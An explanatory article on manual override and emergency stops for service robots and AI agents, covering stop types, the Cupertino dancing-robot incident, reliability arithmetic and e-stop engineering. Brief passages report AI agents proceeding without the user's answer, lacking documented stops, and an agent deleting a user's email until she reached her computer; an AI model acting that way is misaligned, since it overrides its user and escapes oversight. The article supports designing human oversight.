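# Manual override and emergency stop for deployed robots and conversational agents

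## What does it mean to stop or override a robot or a chatbot?

Manual override is any designed way for a person to replace an automated system's decision or action with their own, from briefly pausing the system to taking full control. An emergency stop is a narrower kind of control that lets a person halt a hazardous system with one action and keeps it halted until someone deliberately resets it. Both are old features of machinery in factories, where the people nearby usually know the machine and work for the firm that runs it. Robots now also clean, carry and serve in places open to the public, and chatbots handle email and purchases for people who haven't been trained to use them, so the person who has to intervene may never have looked for the control before.

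### Robots, chatbots and agents

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means only that the machine can do its intended task from what it senses, without human intervention. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, such as carrying goods, guiding visitors, cooking or cleaning. The draft treats industrial and medical robots as separate categories.

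The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, up 24%, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly half move goods, and the next largest groups were hospitality robots and then cleaning robots. Buyers also bought about 7,000 full-size humanoids, which are over 140 cm tall and have a body, head and limbs that look and move like a person's.

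A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a program that exchanges text or speech with a person in ordinary language. A software agent is a program that carries out tasks on computer systems for someone and picks the steps itself. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction when they catalogued 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. To qualify, a product had to work towards a broad goal with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own (requests to other programs, for instance to search the web or edit a file), and have write access to a computer, meaning it could change things there.

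Many chat products now meet that test. Twelve of the 30 agents in the index were chat applications with tools attached. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes a chatbot mode that can browse websites, fill in forms, edit spreadsheets and, once the user has signed it into an account, share files or change account settings. Other chat-style agents edit files and run commands on the user's own machine, so they can delete things. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that OpenAI's newer personal agents, called Dots, schedule meetings and make travel arrangements. Staufer and colleagues point out that one text box now covers everything from answering a question to acting alone on the web, and that people may not anticipate which requests will set off real actions.

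A stop control for a chatbot that can take actions has to halt those actions as well as the text. Cutting off the reply does little good if a command is still running, a purchase is still going through, or the same task is scheduled to run again.

### Four things people call a kill switch

The phrase "kill switch" covers at least four interventions, which differ in who controls the system afterwards and in what it takes to restart it.

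Pausing suspends the work with the intention of resuming it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a self-parking car whose driver sees a group of preschoolers coming, halts the manoeuvre, and lets the car continue once they have passed. (The Federation's statistics leave out passenger vehicles, but a self-parking car fits ISO's definition of a robot well enough.) The chatbot equivalent is pausing a Dot, which users can do at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. This matters more than it would for an ordinary chatbot because a Dot has its own computer and keeps working between conversations.

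Emergency stopping puts safety ahead of the task. A shop worker who sees a floor-cleaning robot heading for a child hits the red button, and the robot halts and stays where it is until somebody resets it. Standards sort machine stops into categories according to whether and when the power goes off. In a chat product, a user who sees the agent doing something wrong stops the task. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* instructs users to do this when ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information. The other half of the definition is that the system stays halted, and whether it does depends on the product. ChatGPT agent tasks can repeat daily, weekly or monthly, and users pause or delete the repeats on a separate schedules page, so someone who stops one bad run may also need to check that page.

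Taking over means that a person does some or all of the work in the system's place. With robots, this is usually teleoperation, in which a person at a remote site controls the robot's motion in real time. According to the Federation, most current humanoid applications are specialised and often need teleoperation. The person does not always have full control. ISO describes a semi-autonomous mode in which manual steering can override the program, but the program's collision avoidance can override the person. In ChatGPT agent, the user can choose "Take over browser", typically to type a password, and then hand control back. The agent tries to resume where it left off, though OpenAI warns that it sometimes has to re-establish the run.

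Permanent shutdown takes the system out of service for good. A restaurant that retires a serving robot disconnects its battery, removes it from the fleet software and sends it back to the supplier. OpenAI similarly closed the website for Operator, an earlier web-browsing agent, but moved its functions into ChatGPT agent. Anyone who asks for an AI system's permanent shutdown probably needs to say whether they mean the product or the capability.

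Using the wrong type of stop or override causes problems. Some trucks have a brake assistant that reacts when a car merges close in front. Herrmann describes drivers who switch it off near motorway entrances to avoid unwanted braking, then forget to switch it back on. They needed a pause that ended by itself after a set time. An emergency stop must not end that way, because a robot that has pinned somebody against a wall could start moving again when the timer ran out.

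A protective stop differs from all four because the machine's own safety system triggers it, for example when a sensor detects a person too close. Even if a robot often halts for people in its path, a person may not be able to stop it when the sensor misses something.

### Who may have to step in

A trained operator has the best chance of stopping or overriding a robot. ISO defines an operator as the person designated to change the robot's parameters and programs and to start, monitor and stop it. It is reasonable to expect an operator to know where each control is, what it does and how to restart the machine afterwards, but operators are often not there when something goes wrong.

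A supervisor is a person assigned to watch one or more systems who has the authority and controls to intervene. In a 2002 paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems*, Scholtz limited the supervisor to monitoring the robots and passing any needed intervention to the right person. Under either definition, the supervisor may be remote, may be watching several robots at once, and knows mainly what the display shows.

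Shop staff work next to the robot every day. They learn its routes and usual behavior, and may know only the two or three commands their job requires. The nearest role in Scholtz's scheme is the "teammate", who can adjust what the robot does in the moment but not its overall plan, and who may have no status display. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, observed that robotics experts had built most interfaces for other robotics experts, and called for designs that suit people who know their own trade but not robots.

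The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics* report distinguishes consumer robots, which are for laypeople, from professional robots, which need a trained operator. That training can be occupational safety training, and a shop or hotel that employs a trained operator may not have one on every shift. The report also counts professional caregivers as laypeople if they have had no specific robot training, so a highly skilled nurse can still be a novice at the robot's controls.

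The user of a chatbot knows what they asked for, so they are well placed to notice that the agent has misunderstood, if they are watching. They may know little about what it has already done. Companies also have an administrator. OpenAI lets the owner of an enterprise workspace switch agent mode on or off and limit it to certain roles, but the compliance logs it offers them contain the conversations and leave out the agent's individual actions. An administrator who relies on those logs could read a request to tidy a shared folder without seeing what happened to the files.

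Bystanders do not operate the system and have no training on it. Scholtz wrote that they "certainly will not" have a status display, yet they need some idea of how the robot behaves because they share a space with it. A bystander may know only what is visible on the machine. Software agents have bystanders too, such as the colleague who receives an agent's email or the business whose booking form it fills in. These people have no stop control, and they may not know that an agent is involved. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI.

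### Designed controls and improvised ones

People who cannot find a control, or do not know that one exists, try something else. An informal intervention is an improvised attempt to stop or redirect a system by means not designed for that purpose, as when restaurant workers grab a robot's arms or a user pleads with an agent in the chat window. A workaround in Herrmann's sense usually changes the procedures around the technology instead, and leaves the system running as it was.

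*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a joint specification from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, makes a related distinction between controlling an AI system through facilities built for that purpose and controlling it through ordinary functions that happen to serve. Suppose the self-parking car is about to roll over the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver could take the wheel. She could also use the car's ordinary obstacle detection by standing between the car and the tree, as Herrmann suggests, so that the car turns sooner. Both methods may save the tree, but the second puts her in front of a moving car and depends on the sensors detecting her. It also gives the car no indication that a person wants something changed, and it may stop working when she walks away.

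Whether an intervention is informal depends on whether somebody designed that route to have that effect, and ideally tested it, not on the gesture alone. Touching a robot can be a proper command if the designers put a sensor there for the purpose. Typing a correction to ChatGPT agent halfway through a task is also a designed way to redirect it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says users can interrupt, change the task, pause it, or stop it and keep the partial results. The same correction has no effect if an agent does not read new messages until it has finished.

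At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. These findings come from public documents, not tests of the controls, so some agents may have undocumented stops, and some documented stops may not work. Still, a user who cannot find the stop in the documentation is likely to improvise, perhaps by closing the window or changing the password to the account the agent is using.

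### Six steps before harm occurs

Whatever form an intervention takes, it prevents the harm only if six things happen in time.

1. Someone notices the problem, which takes both attention and a sign that a person can see or hear.
2. That person decides to act, having judged that the situation is serious enough and that stepping in is up to them.
3. They find the control, possibly on a machine or screen that they have never used.
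4. They operate it correctly, which means reaching it and pressing, holding or selecting the right thing.
5. The signal reaches the system, through a wire, a radio link or a network, and arrives at a part that can halt the action.
6. The system reaches a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without its causing further harm.

The first four belong to the person and the last two to the machine. Scholtz made a similar division in proposing how to evaluate these systems, counting both the time a person takes to specify an intervention and the time the system takes to carry it out. She also wanted evaluators to test separately whether the person had the right information. A person can have that information and still fail to stop the robot, or can stop it without understanding the situation, which a test that records only the outcome would count as a success for the design.

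Noticing that a system needs to be stopped or overridden can be hard. Scholtz cites a study of pilots in which 76% of errors in situational awareness (knowing what is going on around you) came from failing to perceive information they needed. There may also be no malfunction to notice, because, as ISO/IEC observe, a system can be in an unsafe state while operating exactly as specified. For example, a delivery robot that follows its planned route towards an open stairwell door may show no fault light.

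At the second step, people hesitate because an emergency stop can mean a costly interruption and an awkward restart. Herrmann argues that they therefore tend to let the process run. With some agents, the task may continue while the user is still deciding whether to intervene. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records that the agent can ask the user for feedback and then, in some cases, proceed without an answer.

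On the machine's side, ISO/IEC set two conditions for controllability. The system must show its state to the person controlling it, and it must accept and execute their instructions. They call an unsafe state in which the system can no longer receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because of a lost connection, an "out of control state". In that state, the system will not respond even if someone completes the first four steps perfectly.

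The sixth step can fail even after everything has stopped moving. A robot that stops with its wheel on someone's foot is not in a safe state, and cutting its power may make it harder to move. The ISO standard for emergency stops (ISO, 2015) exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Software agents have a similar problem, since stopping one does not recall an email it has already sent.

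## Why does improvised stopping fall short even when it works?

Early in 2026, employees of a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, held on to a dancing humanoid robot until they managed to turn it off. Nobody got hurt. The episode is very weak evidence that restaurant staff can stop a robot like that when they need to, because it was a single success and depended on several things that the next group of employees may not have.

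### The dancing robot in Cupertino

The restaurant belongs to Haidilao, a Chinese hot pot chain, and the robot's job was to dance, greet customers, make heart shapes with its hands and give high-fives. Ngo (2026) relayed a Mercury News report in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* and dated the incident to a few weeks before 18 March 2026. According to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, a diner's two-minute video shows the robot waving its arms and kicking its legs while customers laugh and record it on their phones. The robot then gets too close to a table, and its hands slap the top and send chopsticks and sauce flying.

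One employee struggled to pull the robot away. Futurism described her holding it by the scruff of the neck while using her phone, presumably to look for the controls in the robot's app. Two colleagues joined her, and Ngo wrote that all three had to duck repeatedly to avoid its sauce-covered hands. The robot kept marching in place while they held it.

The accounts disagree about which device the staff used. SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) describes three employees restraining the robot "while one repeatedly tried to shut it off via an app", which could mean three people or four. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* describes them fumbling with a remote control instead of a phone. The phone seems more likely because more of the reports mention it, but the staff could have tried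 both.

KTVU reported that staff eventually deactivated the robot, which froze in the middle of a dance move. An employee said the damage was limited to a few spilled sauces.

An employee and Haidilao gave different explanations of what went wrong. The employee called it human error, saying someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space", according to The Daily Beast. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) also reported that an employee had started the high-energy act by accident. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", in a statement that eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026) quoted. The company said that the robot's movements were preprogrammed, that a guest had asked for it to come closer to the table, and that the limited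 space had affected the performance.

Both accounts could be true. Someone may have moved the robot to the table to please a guest, whom only the company mentions. Someone may then have pressed the wrong button, which only the employee mentions, and started a dance that needed more room.

On either account, the robot was doing what it was programmed to do, so a self-check would probably have found nothing wrong. Unless it had a sensor that could halt the dance when something came within reach of its arms, the people in the room had to stop it.

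### Did the robot have an emergency stop?

The robot probably had a kill switch, but probably not one that a waiter would find in a hurry. Joanna Stern, NBC News' chief tech analyst, said that it should have one but that the servers did not seem to know how to operate it. The American Bazaar wrote that the robot "appears to be an AgiBot X2", a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. If that identification is right, the maker's public documents support Stern.

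According to AgiBot's X2 user manual, the operator triggers an emergency stop by pressing L1, R1 and Create at the same time on the handheld remote, a PlayStation-style game controller. This works from any mode and makes every joint lose force, so the robot collapses to the ground. The Chinese manual for the top version, *灵犀X2 旗舰版用户使用指南*, gives the same three buttons. The phone app also has an emergency stop, in the upper left corner of the screen, but it requires a second confirmation.

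Someone with one hand on the robot and the other on a phone has to open the app, have it connected to this robot, press the corner button and confirm, all while dodging the robot's movements. The remote is quicker if she has it with her and remembers the combination. She has to press exactly the right buttons, because Create, L1 and triangle together make the robot wave its left arm, and Create, R1 and triangle make it wave its right. AgiBot also warns that a remote with a low battery may fail to switch modes. Emergency stop is one of those modes, so a low battery could presumably block it.

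The manual's written instructions mention no emergency stop on the X2's body. The battery in the robot's back has a power button, but switching off takes a short press followed by a hold of about five seconds, and AgiBot lists this as a late step in an ordinary shutdown. UBTECH's humanoid Walker robot has an emergency stop button on its back that cuts the power. UBTECH tells users to press a key on the remote if the robot loses control, and to hit the button if the key does not take effect in time. AgiBot tells users of a different model, the G2, to check that the emergency stop button works before they start. TechSpot quoted a viewer of the Cupertino video who asked why that robot had no big red button on its back.

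The reported ending does not fit the documented emergency stop very well, because an X2 in that mode goes limp and the robot in Cupertino froze. The X2 also has a standing mode that locks its joints in their current positions, and switching to it could have frozen the robot mid-move. Perhaps the employees found some other command in the app, or the robot was a different model or ran different software. Nobody seems to have published which command ended the dance, so the employees may have stopped the robot without finding its emergency stop.

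They also had to break the maker's rules to do it. Grabbing the robot was reasonable next to a table of diners, but AgiBot's manual prohibits direct intervention in the robot's movements until it has completely stopped and is powered off. The manual also tells users to avoid cramped or crowded places and to keep people at least a metre away (elsewhere it gives 50 centimetres, which AgiBot raises to a metre in its online guide). It requires every operator to be trained in emergency response.

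### Other robots that people have blocked or led away

Other cases are less well documented, but improvising worked well in some of them. In Macau, police escorted a robot away after it startled an elderly woman, TechSpot reported, and nobody was injured. The officers had authority over the scene, and a robot that frightens someone by its presence leaves more time to act than one that is swinging its arms.

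In the 1980s, the Two Panda restaurant in Pasadena, California, used two robots, Tanbo R-1 and R-2, to carry orders to tables. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Disco-Blasting Robot Waiters of 1980s Pasadena* quotes Hayashi, who spoke for the restaurant, as saying that "when someone crosses in front of it, it stops". Any customer could therefore stop a robot by stepping into its path, without training or knowing where the controls were. This is about as good as informal intervention gets, and it worked because the robot already responded to obstacles. But the robots also stopped when nobody wanted them to, and Hayashi complained that customers who moved a chair or a table caused trouble.

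Getting in a robot's way does not always stop it. In 2016 a Knightscope security robot ran over a young boy. The company's chief executive told Fortune (2016) that the company was thankful there were no serious injuries. A small child cannot hold back a security robot, and an adult can help only if they are close enough and act quickly enough.

The person nearest the robot may have the least time to stop it, and someone who has just reached out to it is poorly placed to restrain it. At a festival in the Chinese city of Tianjin, a humanoid made by Unitree Robotics lashed out at a visitor who had put out a hand to shake, according to *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry attributes the incident to a programming or sensor error.

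We can't tell from these cases how often improvising works, because people film and share the dramatic ones. A waiter who nudges a stuck tray robot out of the way doesn't make the news, nor does one who fails to and walks around it.

### How little one success shows

Suppose that an improvised stop fails with probability *p* each time somebody tries it, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find out how bad the method could be despite a clean record, statisticians look for the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

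*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability.

| Attempts, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The first row looks odd, but a method that fails 19 times out of 20 still works once in 20, so a single success can't rule out a 95% failure rate at the usual standard. The true failure rate for holding a robot by the neck may be lower, but one video isn't enough to establish that.

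We know more than the video shows, including roughly what the robot weighs and that three adults can usually hold something of that weight. We can include this knowledge by starting from a prior belief and updating it. A person who begins by thinking every failure rate equally likely should, after one success, put the chance of a second at two in three. A person who knows that an X2 weighs 35 to 39 kg might reasonably start out more optimistic and end up higher. But then most of the confidence comes from the robot's weight and the number of staff on shift, and very little from the episode itself, so it should drop if the restaurant buys a heavier robot or opens one evening with only two people on the floor.

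The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble the situation people care about. Three hundred drills with the same strong employee and the same phone would be weak evidence of what would happen on a night when she's off sick. A software update that moves a button in the app makes some of the old results irrelevant. No restaurant is going to have staff restrain its robot 300 times, but engineers can operate a designed control hundreds of times under varied conditions and analyse its parts. They express the result for a safety function as a performance level, from a to e.

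Cupertino isn't clearly a success, either. The staff succeeded if the aim was for nobody to get hurt, but failed if it was to stop the robot before it hit anything, because it had already struck the table. OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California*, another AI-generated entry in the monitor, classed the event as an incident that had caused harm, or a risk of it, and cited the staff's having to restrain the robot. If the stop counts as a failure, the data are one failure in one attempt, which is just as uninformative because it is compatible at the 95% level with any failure rate above 5%. Anyone who wants to learn from drills needs to decide beforehand what counts as a success, including how long the stop may take.

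### Six chances to fail

An intervention has to succeed at all six steps, from someone noticing the problem to the system reaching a safe state. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds about 53% of the time (0.9^6). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 94% of the time. To reach 99% overall, each step has to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the six probabilities for restaurant robots and the multiplication assumes that the steps are independent. In practice they aren't, since panic makes a person both slower to find a control and clumsier at using it, and a well-trained employee is likely to do better at all four of the human steps. With 90% at each step, the true total could be anywhere from 40%, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do, so 53% shouldn't be taken as an estimate. However,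 the total can never be higher than the probability of the least reliable step, and will usually be lower.

One bad step is enough to spoil the rest. If five steps succeed 99% of the time and finding the control succeeds only half the time, the total is about 48%. Something like this seems to have happened in Cupertino. The crash of tableware was hard to miss, and several employees decided to act. The trouble came at the third and fourth steps, finding the control and operating it. A louder alarm would have achieved nothing there, whereas a stop that every employee could reach and recognise might have ended the episode much sooner. (It wouldn't guarantee it, since people also hesitate with a button right in front of them.)

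More helpers do not necessarily improve the odds. Two people who each have a 53% chance of stopping the robot have a 78% chance between them only if their chances are independent, which requires each to have a separate way to stop it. As far as the reports show, the two employees who came to help in Cupertino added strength but no second control. If the app on that one phone had lost its connection, none of the three people holding the robot could have turned it off.

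The arithmetic also leaves out time. If three people subdue a robot after it has knocked over a pot of boiling soup, the sequence is still complete, so the stop is counted as a success unless the definition of success includes a deadline.

### What the staff relied on

The employees in Cupertino relied on physical strength. One person could not pull the robot away, and it took three to restrain it. A good emergency stop takes only one finger to press, so it works equally well for an employee who is small, injured or alone on the floor.

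The waiters also relied on the robot being weak enough to hold. Nobody chose the X2 for that reason, so a restaurant could replace it with a heavier or stronger machine without noticing that staff could no longer stop it by holding it. Making a robot light and limiting its force are legitimate design decisions, but the maker has to state the limit and someone has to check it, rather than leaving waiters to discover it during dinner.

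The people stopping the robot had to be within reach of the arms they were trying to avoid. A remote stop removes that requirement if someone is carrying the remote. A button on the robot's back still requires someone to approach it, but for a second or so instead of for the rest of the dance. Stopping software can also depend on being nearby. The user who had to run to her computer to stop the OpenClaw agent from deleting her email succeeded only because the computer was close by.

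Few of the staff may have known how to stop the robot. Only one employee appears to have been operating the phone, and the others might have been helpless if she had been on her break. In *The robot didn't go rogue*, Boran argues that turning a robot off must be "obvious, immediate, and practiced", and objects in particular to a stop that is a permissioned feature on one staff member's phone. The objection holds even if the X2's emergency stop works perfectly, because nobody can use a control that only one person knows about when that person is away.

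They were also lucky, because the robot could have caused serious burns if it had knocked over the hot soup that the restaurant serves, as The American Bazaar pointed out. Whether it spilled a few sauces or scalded a child may have depended on which table the guest was sitting at. Better design can remove some of that reliance on luck. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, plus a physical emergency brake, neither of which depends on the AI being right. The dance in Cupertino was preprogrammed, so an AI's judgement may not have been involved, but an enforced zone would have been just as useful against a programmed arm movement, and nobody would have needed to find a phone.

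### The case for improvising

The employees still had good reason to step in. Designers plan for the situations they think of, and they may not have thought of a guest who wants the dancing robot to come closer. People at the scene can respond to what actually happens. In a hot pot restaurant, keeping a flailing robot away from the table reduces the danger immediately, even if finding the right screen in the app takes another minute.

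Holding the robot may even have made some ways of stopping it safer. An X2 collapses when it enters emergency stop, and AgiBot tells users to have a protective frame around it. A dining room is unlikely to have one, so pressing the correct buttons next to a table could have dropped 35 kg or more of robot onto the diners. For a planned shutdown without a hoist, AgiBot has one or two people support the robot by a handle on its back and lower it to the floor. A restaurant could reasonably want a similar procedure for emergencies, in which one employee steadies the robot from behind and another presses stop. AgiBot does not offer this for a robot in the middle of a dance, and someone would have to test whether a person can hold the handle without being hit. If the procedure proved safe and the staff practised it, it would no longer be improvised.

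Sometimes it is better to improvise by moving people away from the robot. Clearing the nearest tables gives it the metre of space it should already have had, and nobody has to touch it. This works better when the robot is dancing, because the dance will end, than when it is following someone or heading for the stairs. Staff also have to think of it while a colleague is shouting for help, so it is worth telling them in advance.

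People also have to improvise when the designed control fails. Remotes run out of battery, phones lose their connection, and buttons break. UBTECH evidently expects its remote to fail sometimes, since it tells users what to press next. A second designed control is the better answer to most such failures, but if the backups fail too, people have to use their hands, furniture or whatever else is nearby. If the manual only prohibits this, they have to work out the least dangerous way on the spot. It would help more to say which parts of the robot are safe to hold, how hard it can hit, and when to give up and get everyone out of the way.

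An improvised stop is also useful afterwards if the operator treats it as a failed test of the designed stop. Landymore reported in *Restaurant Re-Deploys Robot After Dishware-Smashing Freakout* that the Cupertino robot soon resumed its usual duties. Ngo reported that it was greeting customers near the entrance, and ABC7 News added that it was dancing more slowly. Slower dancing away from the tables makes a repeat less likely, but it does not make the robot easier to turn off. For that, the restaurant would have to make sure that everyone on the shift can find the stop and has used it at least once.

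## How is a physical emergency stop built?

The emergency stop on most machines is a red button on a yellow background, large enough to hit with the palm. Pressing it breaks an electrical circuit, and the button locks in the pressed position. The machine cannot move again until somebody releases the button and then gives a separate start command. Most of the engineering goes into making sure the stop still works when a wire breaks, a radio link drops out, or the person pressing the button has never seen the machine before.

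### The rules and the reasons for them

The design rules come from ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. The British edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires an emergency stop to start with "a single human action". Each extra step takes time and gives a frightened person another chance to make a mistake. The AgiBot X2's phone app would not meet this requirement, because it adds a confirmation step. The three-button combination on the X2's remote might meet it, since the operator presses all three buttons at once.

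People can also trigger an emergency stop with a rope, a rod, a foot pedal or a bar that they push with their body, according to safety specialists answering a reader's question in the trade magazine Control Design (*What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?*, 2024). A bar would suit some mobile robots, because somebody with both arms full could push it with a hip or a knee. Burro's *Safety Systems* describes a mobile robot with a bumper bar that stops the machine and engages its brakes, just as the red buttons do.

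ISO (2015) says the emergency stop must be available at all times and override every other function. Otherwise people would have to know what mode a robot was in before they could trust the button, since it might not work during a dance, for example. The one limit is that the emergency stop must not impair other protective functions, such as those that release trapped people. If a robot's gripper has closed on someone's hand, pressing the button should not disable the way to open the gripper.

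Under the older European machinery rules that NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive* summarises, the stop order must stay in force until someone specifically overrides it. The person who pressed the button can then leave it to help anyone who is hurt.

Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The person releasing it is standing next to the robot, and may not be the one who pressed it or know why it was pressed. Some robots come close to breaking this rule. Burro's stop button only pauses the current task, and the robot tries to resume it once the stop condition has cleared. *Releasing the emergency stop*, Robot House's instructions for a university's care robot, warns that the robot may immediately head for its old destination after a reset. It tells users to remove obstacles and check the surroundings first, and to restart the navigation module if in doubt. Those instructions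 may be enough in a laboratory, but a waiter releasing the button during the dinner rush probably hasn't read them. A designer can keep most of the convenience of resuming automatically by having the robot store its task and wait for someone to press a separate start button.

The button must be red, and any background behind it yellow where practicable, so that people can find it without reading anything. According to specialists in Control Design, ISO 13850 also keeps text and symbols off the button and its background, with some exceptions. Luiz Shida, of the switch maker IDEC, says this is so that people don't lose time in an emergency working out what the markings mean.

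An emergency stop complements other safety measures but doesn't replace them. Specialists from Sick, a sensor manufacturer, quote an American standard, under which an emergency stop "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard". It does nothing until somebody notices the hazard and reacts, so a company can't fit a serving robot with a red button instead of obstacle sensors. In Cupertino, even a perfect button would probably have stopped the dancing robot only after it had sent the first plates flying.

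### Stops that people trigger and stops that sensors trigger

Pressure-sensitive mats, light curtains and laser scanners can all halt a machine, but the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) excludes them from the definition of an emergency stop device. They trigger protective stops, and a machine that has them still needs an emergency stop.

In practice, a stop triggered by sensors differs from an emergency stop mainly in how it ends. A serving robot that halts for a passing customer can reasonably carry on once the customer has gone, since staff would otherwise have to reset it dozens of times a night. Standard Bots' *4 safety* describes a slightly stricter arrangement for a robot arm, which stops after a collision and restarts its routine when someone presses "Play". But a person who presses the emergency stop may have seen something that no sensor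 can detect, so a clear sensor reading isn't a good enough reason to continue.

Robot House does not distinguish between the two kinds of stop. It uses "emergency stop" for a button press, a lost wireless link, an obstacle and a person stepping too close to the robot, even when the robot is standing still. This is risky. If nine stops out of ten are trivial and all ten look the same, staff will learn to reset the robot without looking, even when a colleague has pressed the button because a child's sleeve is caught in the arm. A light or message that shows which kind of stop has occurred would help.

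### Three ways to bring a machine to rest

A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once, and the machine either coasts or is stopped by its mechanical brakes. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the machine down and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to slow the machine down, but leaves the power on. ISO 13850 permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a motor with power can still move if the software or electronics fail.

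Category 0 is the simplest and depends on the fewest parts. But a tall robot carrying soup may tip over or throw its load if the brakes clamp suddenly, whereas category 1 lets the designer choose a gentler deceleration. The weakness of category 1 is that the motor controller has to work for a second or two longer, and a faulty controller may be the reason for the stop. Designers commonly deal with this by adding a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has come to rest. Doosan Robotics' *Emergency Stop* gives a version of category 1 as the default for the company's robot arms. (Humanoids are harder, since a two-legged robot can fall when the power goes.)

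Category 2 suits many protective stops because the robot can resume quickly. It also appeals to designers worried about slopes. ROBOTIS's *2.3 Emergency Stop Button* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose motors keep their torque after someone presses the button, so that the robot does not slide downhill. That sounds closer to category 2 than to either permitted category. Sliding is a real concern, but spring-applied brakes, which release only when powered, would hold the robot on the slope without any power to the motors.

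### Contacts, channels and failure rates

Current flows through an emergency stop circuit during normal operation, and pressing the button interrupts it, which stops the machine. A broken wire or disconnected plug has the same effect. If pressing the button completed the circuit instead, a broken wire would go unnoticed until somebody needed the button.

A surge of current can weld switch contacts together. In an ordinary switch, a spring pulls the contacts apart, but it may be too weak to break a weld. Emergency stop buttons therefore need "direct opening action", in which rigid parts transmit the force of the person's hand to the contacts and push them apart. The latch that keeps the button down is also mechanical. NIST adds that it must be impossible to engage the device without triggering a stop command. A button that locked down before its contacts had opened would be particularly dangerous,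 because people would see it pressed and assume the machine was safe to touch.

Some faults remain, such as the contact block coming loose from the back of the button, so that pressing the button no longer moves the contacts. Designers guard against single faults by using two channels, each with its own contact, wire and input. Either channel can stop the machine alone. Standard Bots pairs the safety inputs on its control box this way and treats the pair as low if either input falls below 24 volts, so a stray voltage on one wire cannot keep the robot running. Many safety controllers also compare the channels at each press and will not reset if only one opened, so that someone repairs the first fault before a second one appears.

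A second channel helps less if one fault can disable both. Suppose each channel has a one in 1,000 chance of failing when someone presses the button. If the failures are independent, both channels fail once in a million presses. If 5% of failures affect both channels, for instance because one loose block holds both contacts, both fail about once in 20,000 presses, or 50 times as often.

The performance levels in ISO 13849-1 apply to the safety function as a whole. Level d means at least one in ten million but fewer than one in a million dangerous failures per hour:

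10⁻⁷ ≤ dangerous failures per hour < 10⁻⁶

A failure counts as dangerous if it leaves the stop unable to work, so a fault that halts the robot for no reason doesn't count. A robot that runs around the clock (8,760 hours a year) at the worse end of level d has a 0.9% chance of a dangerous failure each year. A company with 1,000 such robots should expect about nine a year. According to the specialists at Sick, ISO 13850 requires at least level c on new equipment, which allows up to three dangerous failures in a million hours.

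Engineers calculate these rates from the failure data for each component, the number of channels, and the share of faults that the self-checks catch, because measuring them by testing would take too long. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure in a million hours would require three million hours without a failure, or 342 years with one robot. The accuracy of the calculated rate depends on the data and on the assumption that faults in the two channels are mostly independent.

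The chance that the button fails when someone presses it depends on both the rate and how long a fault can stay hidden. If dangerous faults arise at 10⁻⁶ per hour and only a test reveals them, a button that staff test once a year won't work about 0.4% of the time on average. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.04%. The performance level covers only the path from the button to the motors, so a button that nobody can reach may still be rated d.

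### Radio links, held switches and screens

A wireless emergency stop should work the same way as the wired circuit. The remote sends a signal continuously, and the robot may move only while it receives that signal. If the remote's battery dies or the remote goes out of range, the robot stops. If the remote transmitted only when someone pressed the button, pressing it with a dead battery would not stop the robot.

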